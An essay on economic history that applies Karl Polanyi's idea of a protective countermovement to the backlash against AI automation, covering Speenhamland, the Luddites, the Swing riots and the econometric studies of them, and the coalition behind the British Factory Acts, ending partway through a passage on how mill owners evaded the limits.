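# Historical countermovements against market disruption as a model of the backlash against AI automation

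## The idea of a protective countermovement

A countermovement is an organised effort to protect people from the effects of expanding markets. Rioters, trade unions, landowners or a parliament that passes a tariff can all mount one. The Hungarian economic historian Karl Polanyi (1944) gave the idea its usual form in *The Great Transformation*. He wanted to explain why the governments of nineteenth-century Europe freed trade and labour from most of their old restraints, then spent the following decades inventing new ones. He argued that the spread of markets and the protective reaction to it advance together. He called this the double movement, and scholars have since applied it to welfare states, globalisation and, most recently, the politics of artificial intelligence.

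### Labour, land and money

Polanyi defines a commodity as something people produce in order to sell, such as cloth or coal. Labour, land and money do not fit this definition. Labour is human activity, and people are not born to supply a wage market. Land is nature, and money is a token of purchasing power that banks and governments create. A full market economy nonetheless needs a price for each of them (wages, rent and interest), so its members have to treat them as if they had been produced for sale. Polanyi therefore calls them fictitious commodities. Commodification means turning such things into goods with a price and a market.

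A merchant can store cotton until the price recovers, but a worker who can't sell his labour still has to eat, and his labour can't sit idle unless he does too. Polanyi expected similar damage if the market alone governed land or money. Rivers would be fouled and the food supply ruined in the case of land, and sound firms would go bankrupt in waves in the case of money. He thought no society could withstand this damage for long.

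Polanyi traces the push to put labour, land and credit on sale to the factory. Under the older "putting-out" system, a merchant handed wool to cottagers and collected the cloth. If trade stopped he lost little, because he had no expensive plant standing idle, and cheap, simple machines in cottages did not change this. A factory owner who had sunk his capital in elaborate machinery needed a steady supply of labour, land and credit, and in a commercial society the way to secure that supply was to make it available for purchase. Polanyi's argument explains reactions against dependence on markets. Applying it to automation adds a step, because a machine that takes over someone's tasks is one of several things, along with slumps and cheap imports, that can make this dependence painful.

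### Planned markets, unplanned protection

Polanyi argues that the state deliberately created free markets, while the protections against them arose without a plan: "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not." Free-market writers had assumed the reverse, that markets grow by themselves and their opponents then conspire against them. Polanyi points out that making markets in England took intricate enclosure acts, a central authority that Parliament set up in 1834 to supervise poor relief, and the inspectors and statisticians whom Jeremy Bentham's followers brought into government. Even cotton, the leading free-trade industry, had grown with the help of tariffs, export bounties and indirect wage subsidies.

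Polanyi uses his opponents' evidence to argue that the countermovement was unplanned. In 1884 the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who opposed state interference, compiled a list of recent "restrictive legislation" that horrified him. It included the testing of food and drink, the inspection of gas works, compulsory vaccination and a ban on coal mines with a single shaft. Polanyi replies that most of the men who passed these acts believed in laissez-faire and were dealing with one practical danger at a time. The jurist A. V. Dicey had looked for "collectivist" opinion that preceded such laws and found none. In 1897 Parliament made employers the insurers of their workers against accidents, with hardly any shift in opinion beforehand.

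Polanyi also compares countries, dating factory inspection to 1833 in England, 1853 in Prussia, 1874 in France and 1883 in Austria. Conservatives and Liberals alternated in passing factory laws in England. Catholics and Social Democrats both contributed to them in Germany, the Church supported them in Austria, and enemies of the Church supported them in France. He argues that such different groups could not have shared an ideology or a conspiracy, so the conditions they faced must have compelled them to act. This is his best evidence, but calling it quasi-experimental, as he does, is too generous because European governments could read one another's statutes. An Austrian law passed fifty years after the English one may be a copy as easily as an independent response.

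### What Polanyi counted as protection

Polanyi's many examples include factory laws, social insurance and trade unions, which protected labour. They also include grain tariffs and land tenure laws, which protected the countryside after cheap transport had brought in overseas grain and upset the lives of tens of millions of rural Europeans.

More surprisingly, central banks protected business. Under the gold standard, which tied currencies to a fixed amount of gold, the money supply could not keep pace with a sudden growth in trade. Prices then fell while wages and other contractual payments did not, and sound firms could fail. A central bank could not prevent the fall in prices, but it could soften the effects and spread them over the whole country. Polanyi also counts cartels, migration laws and colonial policy as protective measures. He notes that Germany entered the depression of 1873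 to 1886 as a free-trading country and came out of it with tariffs, cartels, social insurance and an aggressive colonial policy.

Much of this protection was neither democratic nor kind. Grain tariffs raised the price of bread for townspeople and helped aristocrats, generals and bishops regain influence they had been losing, because they could now pose as guardians of the soil. Polanyi's account also ends in fascism. By the 1920s, he argues, labour was entrenched in parliament and employers in industry, and each side could paralyse the other. Fascists offered a way out of the deadlock that would revive the economy but abolish democratic institutions in both politics and industry. Fascism faded from 1924 to 1929, while markets seemed to be recovering, and became a world power within a few years of the crash. It grew out of the conflict between market and protection and was not itself a protective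 law, but Polanyi sets it beside the New Deal and Soviet socialism as a response to the same breakdown. He says these regimes had only their rejection of laissez-faire in common.

### Objections and replies

Polanyi writes that "society protected itself", and critics have reasonably asked who "society" is. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2016), in *The Muddled Mystique of Karl Polanyi*, finds the distinction between "economy" and "society" poorly defined throughout Polanyi's book. Polanyi saw the difficulty. He says that the challenge comes to society as a whole but the response comes through groups and classes, and that a class wins only when it can draw support from outside it by serving some wider need. This is a decent reply because it directs attention to coalitions, which historians can study. But it does not show that anyone will serve a given need, and many urgent needs in history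 went unserved.

Readers disagree about what kind of actor Polanyi had in mind. Gareth Dale, in *Social democracy, embeddedness, and decommodification*, reports that some read the double movement as a metaphor for class struggle, while others read it as class reconciliation, with workers and capitalists, or peasants and aristocrats, joining against foreign competition. Dale also describes a dispute between a "soft" Polanyi, for whom protection corrects capitalism and keeps it going, and a "hard" one, for whom nothing short of ending the market in labour is enough. Polanyi's letters and lectures support both readings. The dispute matters for forecasting because the soft reading implies that a countermovement settles into a stable compromise, while the hard reading implies that the conflict continues.

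A more damaging complaint is that almost any policy can count as part of the countermovement. If the state had to act both to create markets and to protect people from them, a historian can assign a statute to whichever side suits the argument. Polanyi cites antitrust law as proof that even liberals resort to "collectivist" methods, although its purpose is to keep markets competitive. His examples also include a London fire brigade. But he gives a stricter test when he writes that protective measures aim at steadier incomes, less flexible wages, less mobile labour, public control of natural resources and a managed currency. Applying this test would improve his list by removing many of its entries.

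Hodgson also accuses Polanyi of contradicting himself. Polanyi insists that labour is not a commodity but describes how it had to become one, and he calls markets self-regulating while describing the officials who kept them running. The first charge has a fair answer, since Polanyi says plainly that the transformation was a fiction on which people organised real institutions. The second is harder to answer, because if the self-regulating market was only ever a utopia, protection cannot have wrecked its self-regulation, yet that is how Polanyi explains the collapse of the 1930s.

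The factual dispute centres on Speenhamland in Berkshire, where magistrates met in May 1795, a time of great distress, and tied poor relief to the price of bread. When a gallon loaf cost one shilling, a labouring man was to have three shillings a week, plus one shilling and sixpence for his wife and for each other member of the family. The parish made up whatever his wages did not cover. Polanyi believed that this scale spread over most of the countryside, that employers cut wages because the parish would pay the difference, and that labourers stopped trying to work well. He thought the system held back a true labour market until Parliament abolished it in 1834, and that it ruined the people it was meant to help. He blamed this ruin partly on the laws against trade unions, without which he thought the allowances might have raised wages.

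Block and Somers (2003), sociologists who share much of Polanyi's outlook, reviewed four decades of later research for *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* and concluded that the evidence contradicts this account. Few parishes used the bread scale continuously. Spending on relief rose sharply mainly in the south-east, where rural crafts were dying and farm work was seasonal. Farmers who cut wages risked losing their best workers to the next parish, and parish officers, who knew everyone, refused people they thought were shirking. Relief came to about 8 per cent of family income in the low-wage farming districts between 1821 and 1840, hardly enough to destroy the habit of work. Block and Somers attribute the poverty to enclosure, the loss of craft income and a long deflation, which the government made worse by returning the pound to its pre-war value in gold. The famous evidence against relief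 came from a Royal Commission that collected stories from local officials, mostly clergymen, and hardly ever questioned a recipient.

The labour historian G. D. H. Cole read half of Polanyi's manuscript in 1943 and wrote back that it made Speenhamland far too universal, but the text had already gone to the publisher. The mistake stayed in the book, and when President Nixon's staff were later working on a guaranteed income for poor families, an aide circulated extracts from the Speenhamland chapter as a warning. Nixon asked for an inquiry into whether Polanyi had his history right.

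Polanyi's idea of a double movement survives the correction to his account of Speenhamland, but his main example of protection that destroys the people it protects does not, because the relief now looks modest and useful. His starting date is also lost. If Speenhamland never blocked the labour market, then the market did not begin in 1834, and the speed of society's reaction can't be measured from that year.

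In *A triple movement?*, the philosopher Nancy Fraser largely accepts Polanyi's account of unregulated markets but asks whom social protection served. Post-war welfare states often assumed a "family wage" earned by a husband, so in her view they protected male authority as much as they protected society. Rich countries limited protection to people within their borders and excluded colonised and formerly colonised peoples who had helped to pay for it. Officials turned citizens into clients. The feminist, anti-racist and anti-imperialist movements of the 1960s and after attacked all this, and they do not fit on either side of Polanyi's division between markets and social protection. Fraser therefore adds a third force, emancipation. Her argument suggests that people who resist a protective measure are not necessarily siding with the market, and that a coalition can split over whom to protect.

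### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that governments protect workers when workers can force them to, by voting or by stopping production. Fraser describes how this worked in the 1930s. Factories gathered workers in one place, which made organising easier, and the threat of a strike had force because profits depended on their labour. If this explanation is right, protection should rise and fall with union membership and the share of people who can vote. That may explain much of the twentieth century, but it explains the earliest protections poorly, because England had factory inspectors in 1833, when few workers could vote and unions had little legal security.

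Others explain the countermovement by the self-interest of the firms and trades it protected. Liberal writers from Spencer to Ludwig von Mises agreed with Polanyi that a countermovement had happened, but blamed it on greedy manufacturers, landlords and unions. Polanyi replied that greed explains why grain growers wanted high prices, but not how they kept persuading the people who bought the grain to go along. Economists answer that a tariff gains each grower a lot and costs each buyer only a little, so only the growers organise. Polanyi's argument is stronger for mundane regulations. One act required bakers to clean their bakehouses with soap and hot water every six months. It is hard to see whose profits that served, although a large bakery might not have minded a rule that burdened its smaller rivals more.

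Officials and party politicians may also act first, for their own reasons. An inspector may find an abuse and ask for wider powers, or a mayor may expect a municipal gas works to win votes. Some of Polanyi's own evidence supports this explanation. If Dicey was right that no public demand came before the protective laws, somebody in office must have thought of them, and Polanyi describes the system of inspection and statistics that Parliament built up after 1832. Joseph Chamberlain, a capitalist, brought in municipal utilities in Birmingham, and Karl Lueger, an antisemitic Catholic politician, did the same in Vienna. Polanyi reads this as proof of a common underlying need, but both men could equally have been ambitious politicians who noticed the same opportunity. To tell the explanations apart, a historian has to find out who proposed a measure, who could have blocked it and who acted before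 the protests began.

### A chain that evidence can break

Polanyi's idea of a protective countermovement is too vague to be proven wrong. It becomes testable when broken into a causal chain of six steps: displacement, unrest, attribution, coalition, policy, and the policy's effect on the technology or trade that caused the displacement.

Displacement means that workers lose jobs, hours or pay because a machine, an import or software now does their tasks. Exposure is how far a technology or imports could take over the tasks of a worker or a place, whether or not they have done so. People may protest at either, so a theory about actual losses differs from one about feared losses. Unrest includes petitions and strikes as well as riots. Attribution is whom or what people blame, such as machines, employers, foreigners or the government. A protective coalition is the set of groups, often with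 different motives, that together get a measure passed.

Rural England after 1813 shows why each link needs checking, because displacement and unrest there were followed by less protection for the poor. Grain prices fell, farmers cut their workforce, and some bought threshing machines, which threatened work that could fill a quarter of the farming year. In 1830 labourers rioted and smashed machines. According to Block and Somers, the riots weakened elite support for poor relief. The Royal Commission then blamed rural misery on relief itself rather than on monetary policy, and a Parliament that the middle class had newly entered passed the harsh Poor Law of 1834. The outcome seems to have depended on what was blamed for the misery, which the poor did not control.

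Policy takes three forms, which differ in how they treat the cause of the loss. Compensation pays or insures people for their losses but leaves the technology alone. Unemployment benefit is the standard case, and Speenhamland was an early one. Compensation may even help a technology spread by making its effects easier to bear. Restriction limits whether, where, how fast or on what terms anyone may use a technology or trade across a border. Examples include tariffs, caps on working hours and moratoriums, which are temporary legal halts to an activity. Enablement speeds adoption through subsidies, infrastructure and support for firms, as when the United States subsidised its railways. Governments mix these forms. A tariff restricts imports and also supports the home industry, and some English parishes used poor-relief money to reimburse farmers who took on the unemployed. Polanyi observes that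 by the 1880s countries could usually bring in free-market institutions only together with protective ones, so an adopted technology and a protective law can be parts of one bargain.

It is difficult to show that one link leads to the next. Towns that lose jobs differ from other towns in many ways, so a correlation between job losses and angry votes proves little by itself. Researchers therefore look for an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts the supposed cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause.

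The timing of a countermovement would be predictable if the legislative lag fell within a range narrow enough for evidence to contradict it. The lag is the time from the start of a disruption to the first protective law, or to the first one enforced, which can come much later. Polanyi offers little help in estimating it. He says that reactions set in "almost instantly" once England had a labour market, which he dates to 1834, but English factory inspection began in 1833. He also says that unions gave workers sufficient protection only from the 1870s, and that Germany went through England's domestic development half a century later.

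To predict a coalition, a forecaster would have to name its members beforehand. "Those whom the market hurts" is too vague, and party labels would not work either, since very different parties passed the factory laws of Germany, Austria and France. The structure might repeat, with the injured group finding an ally that has its own motives. To predict the form of policy, the forecaster would have to say whether compensation, restriction or enablement will come first, and how strict it will be. The 1930s suggest that this is hard, since the same world crisis was followed by American labour law and by Nazi dictatorship.

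The choice of cases can also bias the test. Historians remember the disruptions that produced a famous law or riot, and a list of those will always show a reaction. A fair test must also include disruptions that produced little. Fraser describes a possible example in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. She thought the damage resembled that of the 1930s as Polanyi described it, yet no broad protective front formed. She considers weak leadership, the decline of organised labour and the loss of national control over economic policy, and finds that even together they do not quite explain its absence. She was writing soon after the American election of 2012 and might have reached a different verdict later, but a prediction of a countermovement can never be proved wrong if it has no time limit.

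## Machine breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

English workers twice tried to stop machines by breaking them. From 1811 the Luddites smashed knitting frames, shearing frames and power looms in the Midlands and the North. In 1830 farm labourers across the south and east destroyed threshing machines and burned barns and hayricks in the Captain Swing riots, named after the signature on many threatening letters. Soldiers and courts ended both movements. Both are awkward cases for Polanyi's idea, because the workers threatened by machines resisted forcefully but won no law to protect them. The Swing riots are unusually well recorded, so economists can test whether machines caused the unrest and what the unrest changed.

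### The Luddites

The Luddites claimed to follow Ned Ludd, a probably mythical apprentice said to have wrecked a knitting frame in anger. They belonged to several trades with different complaints.

The attacks began in Nottinghamshire in March 1811 and soon reached Leicestershire and Derbyshire. The framework knitters of these counties made stockings and lace at home or in small shops, usually on frames they rented from a hosier, the merchant who bought their work. The stocking frame was more than two hundred years old, and the knitters objected less to the frame than to the hosiers' practices. Some hosiers sold "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn together from pieces of wide knitted cloth, which gave the trade a bad name. They also hired workers who had served no apprenticeship, paid in goods instead of money and lowered piece rates. The knitters often spared the frames of hosiers who kept to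 the customary rates.

The croppers of the West Riding of Yorkshire were a clearer case of displacement. They did skilled, well-paid work, raising the nap of woollen cloth and trimming it with heavy hand shears. Gig mills could raise the nap and shearing frames could trim it with far fewer people, and the croppers wanted these machines gone. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked mills that used power looms, which threatened handloom weavers, a much larger group than the croppers. They burned a mill at Westhoughton in April 1812. Bread was expensive that spring, and it is hard to separate the machine breaking there from the food riots.

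Most of these workers had tried the law first. A Tudor statute banned gig mills, and from 1802 the croppers raised money, hired lawyers and petitioned Parliament to have it enforced. Parliament instead suspended the old woollen laws in 1803, renewed the suspension every year and repealed the laws in 1809. The framework knitters had failed to get a law on wages in 1779. In 1812, while the attacks continued, they tried again with a bill against cut-ups and payment in goods. The Commons passed a weakened version, but the Lords rejected it. The weavers had petitioned unsuccessfully for a minimum wage. The croppers' case fits Polanyi's remark that laissez-faire was planned, since Parliament deliberately removed a law that already protected them.

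The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the disturbed counties. Frame breakers had faced up to fourteen years' transportation since 1788, and in March 1812 Parliament raised the penalty to death. Lord Byron, who had an estate in Nottinghamshire, opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords. Prosecutors still relied mostly on older laws. In January 1813 seventeen men were hanged at York after a special court convicted them of murdering a mill owner, attacking a mill, and stealing arms and money.

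Some hosiers paid better rates for a while, but the croppers gained nothing. By one contemporary count, Yorkshire had 5 gig mills in 1806 and 72 in 1817, while the number of shears worked by machinery rose from 100 to 1,462. By 1817, about a third of the county's 3,378 croppers had no work at all. In the Midlands, the lace manufacturer John Heathcoat moved his business to Devon after Luddites wrecked his Loughborough factory in 1816, so the violence had some influence on where machines ran.

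### Did threshing machines cause the Swing riots?

Labourers threshed grain by hand, beating it out of its husks with a flail, and earned up to half of their winter income this way. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but early models were expensive and broke down, and farmers did not buy many until after 1810. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one ten times. Horses could drive the machine and women and boys could work it, so it created no skilled jobs for the men it replaced.

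The riots began in Kent in August 1830, after a failed harvest in 1829. They grew to about 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. Most incidents took other forms, including arson, robbery, threatening letters and crowds demanding higher wages. Historians have blamed enclosure, the poor laws, returning soldiers and Irish immigration as well as the machines. The number of machines attacked can't establish whether they caused the riots, since people may break a machine because it is valuable and belongs to someone they hate.

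Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, make the best attempt to isolate the effect of threshing machines on unrest. No one had kept a register of the machines, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from January 1800 to July 1830. They found 549 advertisements that mentioned a thresher, including notices of farms for sale or lease with one and manufacturers' lists of customers. They added machines described in official farming surveys and matched the result to records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes where they found at least one machine, compared with 13.6 per cent where they found none. In a regression with controls including population density, occupations and distance from the first riots, each extra machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per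 parish.

Machines and riots might still share a cause, so Caprettini and Voth use soil as an instrumental variable. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on light soil because heavy clay held water and was difficult to work. As the share of heavy soil in a parish rises from zero to 100 per cent, the number of recorded machines falls by half, and riots fall too. Since farmers did not choose their subsoil, this difference in riots should come from the machines, provided that soil did not affect unrest in 1830 in any other way.

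This method gives a far larger effect: 6.4 to 6.6 extra riots per machine. Caprettini and Voth suggest why the simple estimate could be too low. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. The newspapers also missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had ever appeared in an advertisement for one. The simple method counts the other 284 as parishes without machines, so their riots reduce the measured difference between parishes with and without machines.

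Machines missing from the records also raise the instrumental estimate, which divides the effect of soil on riots by its effect on recorded machines. A parish made up entirely of heavy soil had 0.218 fewer riots and 0.034 fewer recorded machines than one with none, which gives 6.4 riots per recorded machine. If the records include only about one machine in nine, as the 36 parishes out of 320 imply, the true difference in machines was about nine times larger. The effect would then be roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is much easier to believe.

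Even so, the estimate implies too many riots. The data contain about 600 recorded machines, which at 6.4 riots each would account for some 3,800 riots, but only about 3,000 took place. Correcting for missing machines leaves this total unchanged, because there are nine times as many machines with a ninth of the effect. Sampling error could explain the excess, since the margin of error extends down to about half that total. The machines whose presence depended on soil may also have been in unusually riotous places, or soil may have affected unrest other than through machines. Caprettini and Voth find no relation between heavy soil and poor relief, occupations or riots before 1830. This rules out the more obvious alternatives, but not the failed harvest of 1829, which could have hit wheat parishes hardest just before the riots began. The evidence that machines caused unrest is good, but the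 figure of six riots per machine is unreliable.

The effect also depended on how else labourers could make a living. Caprettini and Voth find that the association between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to fifteen manufacturing centres. They suggest that labourers there could leave for the towns, while those further away had to stay and fight for their winter work. The association was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had once kept a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil method becomes too weak when they divide the sample, so they rely on simple regressions. The pattern makes sense, but towns also differ from remote villages in more than job offers.

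### How the riots spread

Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, compared each of 10,335 parishes with itself over the 40 weeks from the end of June 1830. Soil, poverty and enclosure hardly changed within those weeks, so they could not explain why a riot in one village came soon after a riot in a neighbouring one. Machines can't explain why a parish rioted in a particular week of November either.

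One riot within 10 kilometres raised the expected number of riots in a parish the following week by 0.0029, more than half the average of 0.0054 per parish per week. The average parish also had 34 neighbours to which unrest could spread. At the height of the movement, a single riot led, on average, to more than one further riot nearby within a week, which is why the movement grew so rapidly.

News travelled by word of mouth between neighbours and at local fairs. Aidt and colleagues found no sign that riots spread faster near coach stops or near towns that published newspapers. Small actions such as arson and threatening letters spread about twice as readily as large ones, perhaps because anybody could copy them. Unrest also spread more in parishes that had sent many petitions to Parliament on subjects such as slavery. Aidt and colleagues take these petitions as a sign of local activists,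 which is a reasonable guess, although petitions are only a rough measure of organisation. Arrests reduced later rioting in the parish where they were made but not in neighbouring parishes.

An earlier working paper by Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2017) estimated that contagion multiplied the effect of local social and economic conditions by 2.65. The locations of the riots are therefore a poor guide to where people had lost work, because some villages rioted mainly in response to riots in neighbouring villages. Contagion may also explain part of the oversized soil estimate. Parishes with light soil could have neighbours with light soil, so some of the riots attributed to a parish's own machines may have spread from a neighbouring parish.

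### What the riots did to Parliament

The Duke of Wellington's Tory government took no action against the rioters until 11 November 1830 and told local magistrates to protect property themselves. Some local authorities made concessions, though many had no power to grant what the labourers wanted. The Whigs, who took office under Earl Grey later that month, were much harsher. They sent troops, paid for information and set up special courts. Within a month they had arrested 2,000 people. Judges passed 252 death sentences, most of which they or the government reduced to transportation or prison.

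The Whigs were also the party of parliamentary reform. At most three per cent of the English population could vote, landowners in practice controlled many seats, and most of the new industrial cities had no seats of their own. A reform bill passed its first Commons vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. Grey called an election, which became a referendum on the bill, and won a solid majority. The Great Reform Act followed in June 1832.

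Some political economists think that rulers share power when they fear a revolution. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, tested this by counting the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats that the Whigs and their Radical allies won there. Across England, this share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this rise to the riots, although their own figure of 5.2 points is closer to two-fifths. The riots did not predict how these constituencies had voted in 1830, before the unrest spread, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no difference. Aidt and Franck conclude that voters who had seen the violence firsthand wanted a limited reform to keep middle-class radicals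 from joining forces with the rural poor.

They also used an instrumental variable, the number of days it took to walk from Sevenoaks in Kent, where they say the riots began. This estimate of the effect was about five times larger, enough to explain the whole Whig gain. They therefore argue that the Whigs would not have won their majority without the riots, and that reform would have come eventually, "but not in 1832".

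The political scientist Sebastian Saiegh disputes this in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* (2024), arguing that the large instrumental-variable estimate is a product of the method. Aidt and Franck assume every riot had the same effect everywhere, but a first riot may matter less than a sixth, and some constituencies reacted more than others. The simple and instrumental-variable methods weight these cases differently, so they can produce different estimates even when neither is biased.

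In an online appendix, Saiegh raises the more basic problem that constituencies in the same county are all about equally far from Sevenoaks, so they aren't fully separate pieces of evidence. Without control variables, Aidt and Franck estimate that each riot added 1.32 percentage points. Once Saiegh allows for the grouping by county, the plausible range runs from about minus 1 to plus 3 points, which includes zero.

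Using several methods, Saiegh estimates that the riots could have changed between 23 and 30 seats, or 46 on a wider measure that counts riots within 50 kilometres. Each seat that switches sides changes the majority by two votes, so 46 seats would change it by 92. The government won its 42 divisions on reform by an average of 96.5 votes. Saiegh concludes that the bill would have passed even without the riots.

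The lower estimates support this conclusion well. The highest leaves the government only four or five votes to spare, and an average hides the close divisions. Saiegh checked the 36 votes in committee and found that taking 26 seats from the government would have reversed six of them. Five concerned particular boroughs and the sixth concerned the voting rights of freemen who lived elsewhere, and none of the reversals would have defeated the bill. A smaller majority might also have encouraged the House of Lords to hold out longer, which recounting Commons votes cannot measure. The riots probably won the Whigs some seats, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that they were necessary for reform.

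Other evidence also points to a modest role. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) finds that violence in towns had some influence on how members of Parliament voted in March 1831, but violence in the countryside did not. In *Suffrage Reform and Financial Volatility*, Cox and Saiegh (2022) examine government bond prices, which should have fallen sharply if investors expected a revolution. They attribute the price movements to speculation over events in Europe and changes of government at home.

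*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh, 2023) argues that the Reform Act served a different purpose, which was to make property owners willing to fund professional police. Landowners had long refused to pay for police because they feared the king would control the force. Once the Whigs had limited the king's spending and his influence over elections, property owners felt safe enough to pay. An 1835 law required reformed towns to have a police force. According to the article's online appendix, police spending per head rose about 77 per cent more in towns with an average number of arrested rioters within 30 kilometres than in towns with none. The gap depends heavily on the radius and is only about 13 per cent at 10 kilometres. But the direction is plausible, since people who had just lived through riots had reason to want constables.

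Even if the riots did help to bring about reform, the labourers got nothing from it. The Reform Act raised the electorate from 2 or 3 per cent of the population to between 4 and 6 per cent by adding people with property. The Parliament elected under the new rules passed the Factory Act of 1833, which did nothing for farm workers, and then the Poor Law of 1834, which cut the rioters' relief.

### What happened to the machines

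Machine breakers wanted to restrict the use of machines, so their success can be judged by whether farmers stopped using them. In *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged that threshing machines did not return on the old scale and that the labourers had been more successful than any other machine breakers of the century. Some farmers also reportedly held back from saving labour. Around 1850, one in Oxfordshire had so many men "thrown upon him" that he had them dig his fields with spades instead of using a plough.

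The 2017 discussion paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported in its abstract that in areas with Swing riots, "technology adoption and patenting rates slowed down for decades thereafter". If so, a few months of violence by people without votes restricted a technology for a generation. But the abstract that Caprettini and Voth published in 2020 omits this sentence, and the main text of the article reports no such finding. They may have cut it to save space, as the journal prints only short papers, or they may have lost confidence in it. Either way, later writers should not cite the slowdown as an established fact.

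It would also be difficult to prove. Riots broke out where farmers had already bought machines, so adoption had less room to grow there. After 1830, farmers who owned threshers also had good reason not to mention them in newspapers, so a drop in advertisements need not mean there were fewer machines.

Resistance can also speed up invention. *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution* (Aurich and Dittmar, 2023), a preliminary draft, compares strike reports in *The Times* with patents in each industry between 1790 and 1850. Each additional strike report was associated with 1.2 per cent more patents in the same industry and year, and with 2.3 per cent more in textiles. After Parliament legalised trade unions in 1824, mistakenly expecting this to calm them, each strike report in textiles was associated with a further 7.6 per cent rise in patents.

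Their best example is the self-acting mule, a machine that spun cotton with much less skilled labour. Factory owners facing a strike by their spinners hired the engineer Richard Roberts to invent it, and he patented it in 1825. Wages for spinners on the older hand mule then fell. Aurich and Dittmar found a similar shift across the textile industry after 1824. Inventors turned towards tasks in which workers had not organised, and the pay of women and other low-paid factory workers rose relative to that of the skilled men who had organised.

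The evidence linking strikes to patents is convincing but limited. The association held when Aurich and Dittmar accounted for wages and output in each industry, which addresses the concern that a boom produced both strikes and inventions. But newspaper reports are an imperfect count of strikes, and many patents never led to a working machine. Strikes also had no detectable relation to the most important 5 per cent of textile patents.

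These findings don't contradict the stories about threshing machines, because strikes and machine breaking give employers different incentives. A strike makes workers less dependable, so an owner has more reason to buy a machine that replaces them. A farmer who expects a mob to break his threshing machine has a reason to keep hiring men to thresh by hand. The spinners of 1825 could stop production, but they could not make Roberts's new mule too risky to own, and mill owners bought it.

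## The coalition behind the British Factory Acts

Between 1802 and 1850 the British Parliament passed Factory Acts that limited working hours in textile mills. The first protected pauper children. By 1850 the Acts fixed the working day of women and young people and, in practice, of many of the men who worked beside them. The Luddites and the Swing rioters had won no such protection. Mill workers had allies in both parties, in the Church and among mill owners, and they campaigned for shorter hours for children, though many also wanted them for themselves.

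### What the Acts limited and who enforced them

| Act | Whom it covered | Main limits | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Parish apprentices in cotton and woollen mills | 12 hours a day, no night work | Local magistrates, unevenly |
| 1819 | Children and under-16s in cotton mills | No work under age 9, 12 hours a day | Local magistrates, unevenly |
| 1833 | Under-18s in most textile mills | No work under 9 except in silk; 48 hours a week for under-13s (phased in by 1836); 69 hours for older ones; no night work | Four government inspectors |
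| 1844 | Women as well | 12 hours a day for women and young people, half-time work for children | Inspectors with wider powers |
| 1847 | Women and young people | 10 hours a day, 58 a week | Inspectors, but many owners evaded it |
| 1850 | Women and young people | Work only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., 60 hours a week | Inspectors, with a rule they could check |

*A History of Factory Legislation* by Hutchins and Harrison, first published in 1903, treats the Act of 1802 as an extension of the poor law. Parishes apprenticed orphans to mill owners, so the state was already responsible for these children. Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner and father of the later prime minister, proposed the Act because he knew of gross mismanagement in his own factories and had no time to correct it. The Act passed with little or no opposition. It soon had little effect because steam power let owners build in towns,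 where they could hire children from their parents, and the limit on hours did not apply to these "free" children.

The Act of 1819 did apply to them, but only in cotton mills. Robert Owen, a mill owner who had already cut hours in his own works, had drafted a bill with a minimum age of ten, a day of ten and a half hours for everyone under eighteen, and paid inspectors. Parliament lowered the age to nine, lengthened the day to twelve hours and left enforcement to the magistrates, some of whom owned mills. By 1831 Parliament had barred mill owners, and their fathers, sons and brothers, from judging cases.

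This did not solve the problem, because few cases reached a magistrate. Outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so only a worker could report an offence, and one who did could not find another job in the district. Many workers were offenders themselves, because a cotton spinner often hired and paid his own "piecers", the children who joined broken threads. In seventy Lancashire mills, about half of the workers under eighteen were employed by other workers rather than by the owner. Lord Ashley, the Tory who led the parliamentary campaign from 1833, wanted bigger fines and prison for a third offence. But harsher penalties would not have made workers more willing to inform on their employers or each other.

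Several mill owners told a royal commission in 1833 that only inspectors with a right of entry could enforce the law. The commissioners remarked that the idea came chiefly from owners who wanted to bring their rivals' hours down to their own, but adopted it anyway. The resulting Act appointed four inspectors, who could enter any working mill, question anyone, make binding rules and exercise a magistrate's powers. Campaigners for a ten-hour day ridiculed the inspectors as tools of the owners, but by 1836 they were defending the Act against a government bill to let twelve-year-olds work full time. The government won by two votes but dropped the bill.

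The economist Clark Nardinelli notes in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) that the inspectors did not begin to enforce the Act until after a factory census in 1835. The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle argues that the fines were too small and the enforcement too lax to deter employers or families much. The inspectors' reports may have mattered as much as their enforcement. They visited mills regularly and described how owners evaded the law, and Parliament adopted several of the remedies they proposed in 1844.

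### How owners got round the limits

Some owners lied about children's ages. England did not register births until 1837, so the inspectors relied on surgeons' certificates stating that a child had the ordinary strength and appearance of a nine-year-old. Cow doctors and dentists signed some of them. Owners could also send an older child to the doctor and use the certificate for a younger one. A boy in Glasgow went from one doctor to the next and sold his certificates for a shilling or two.

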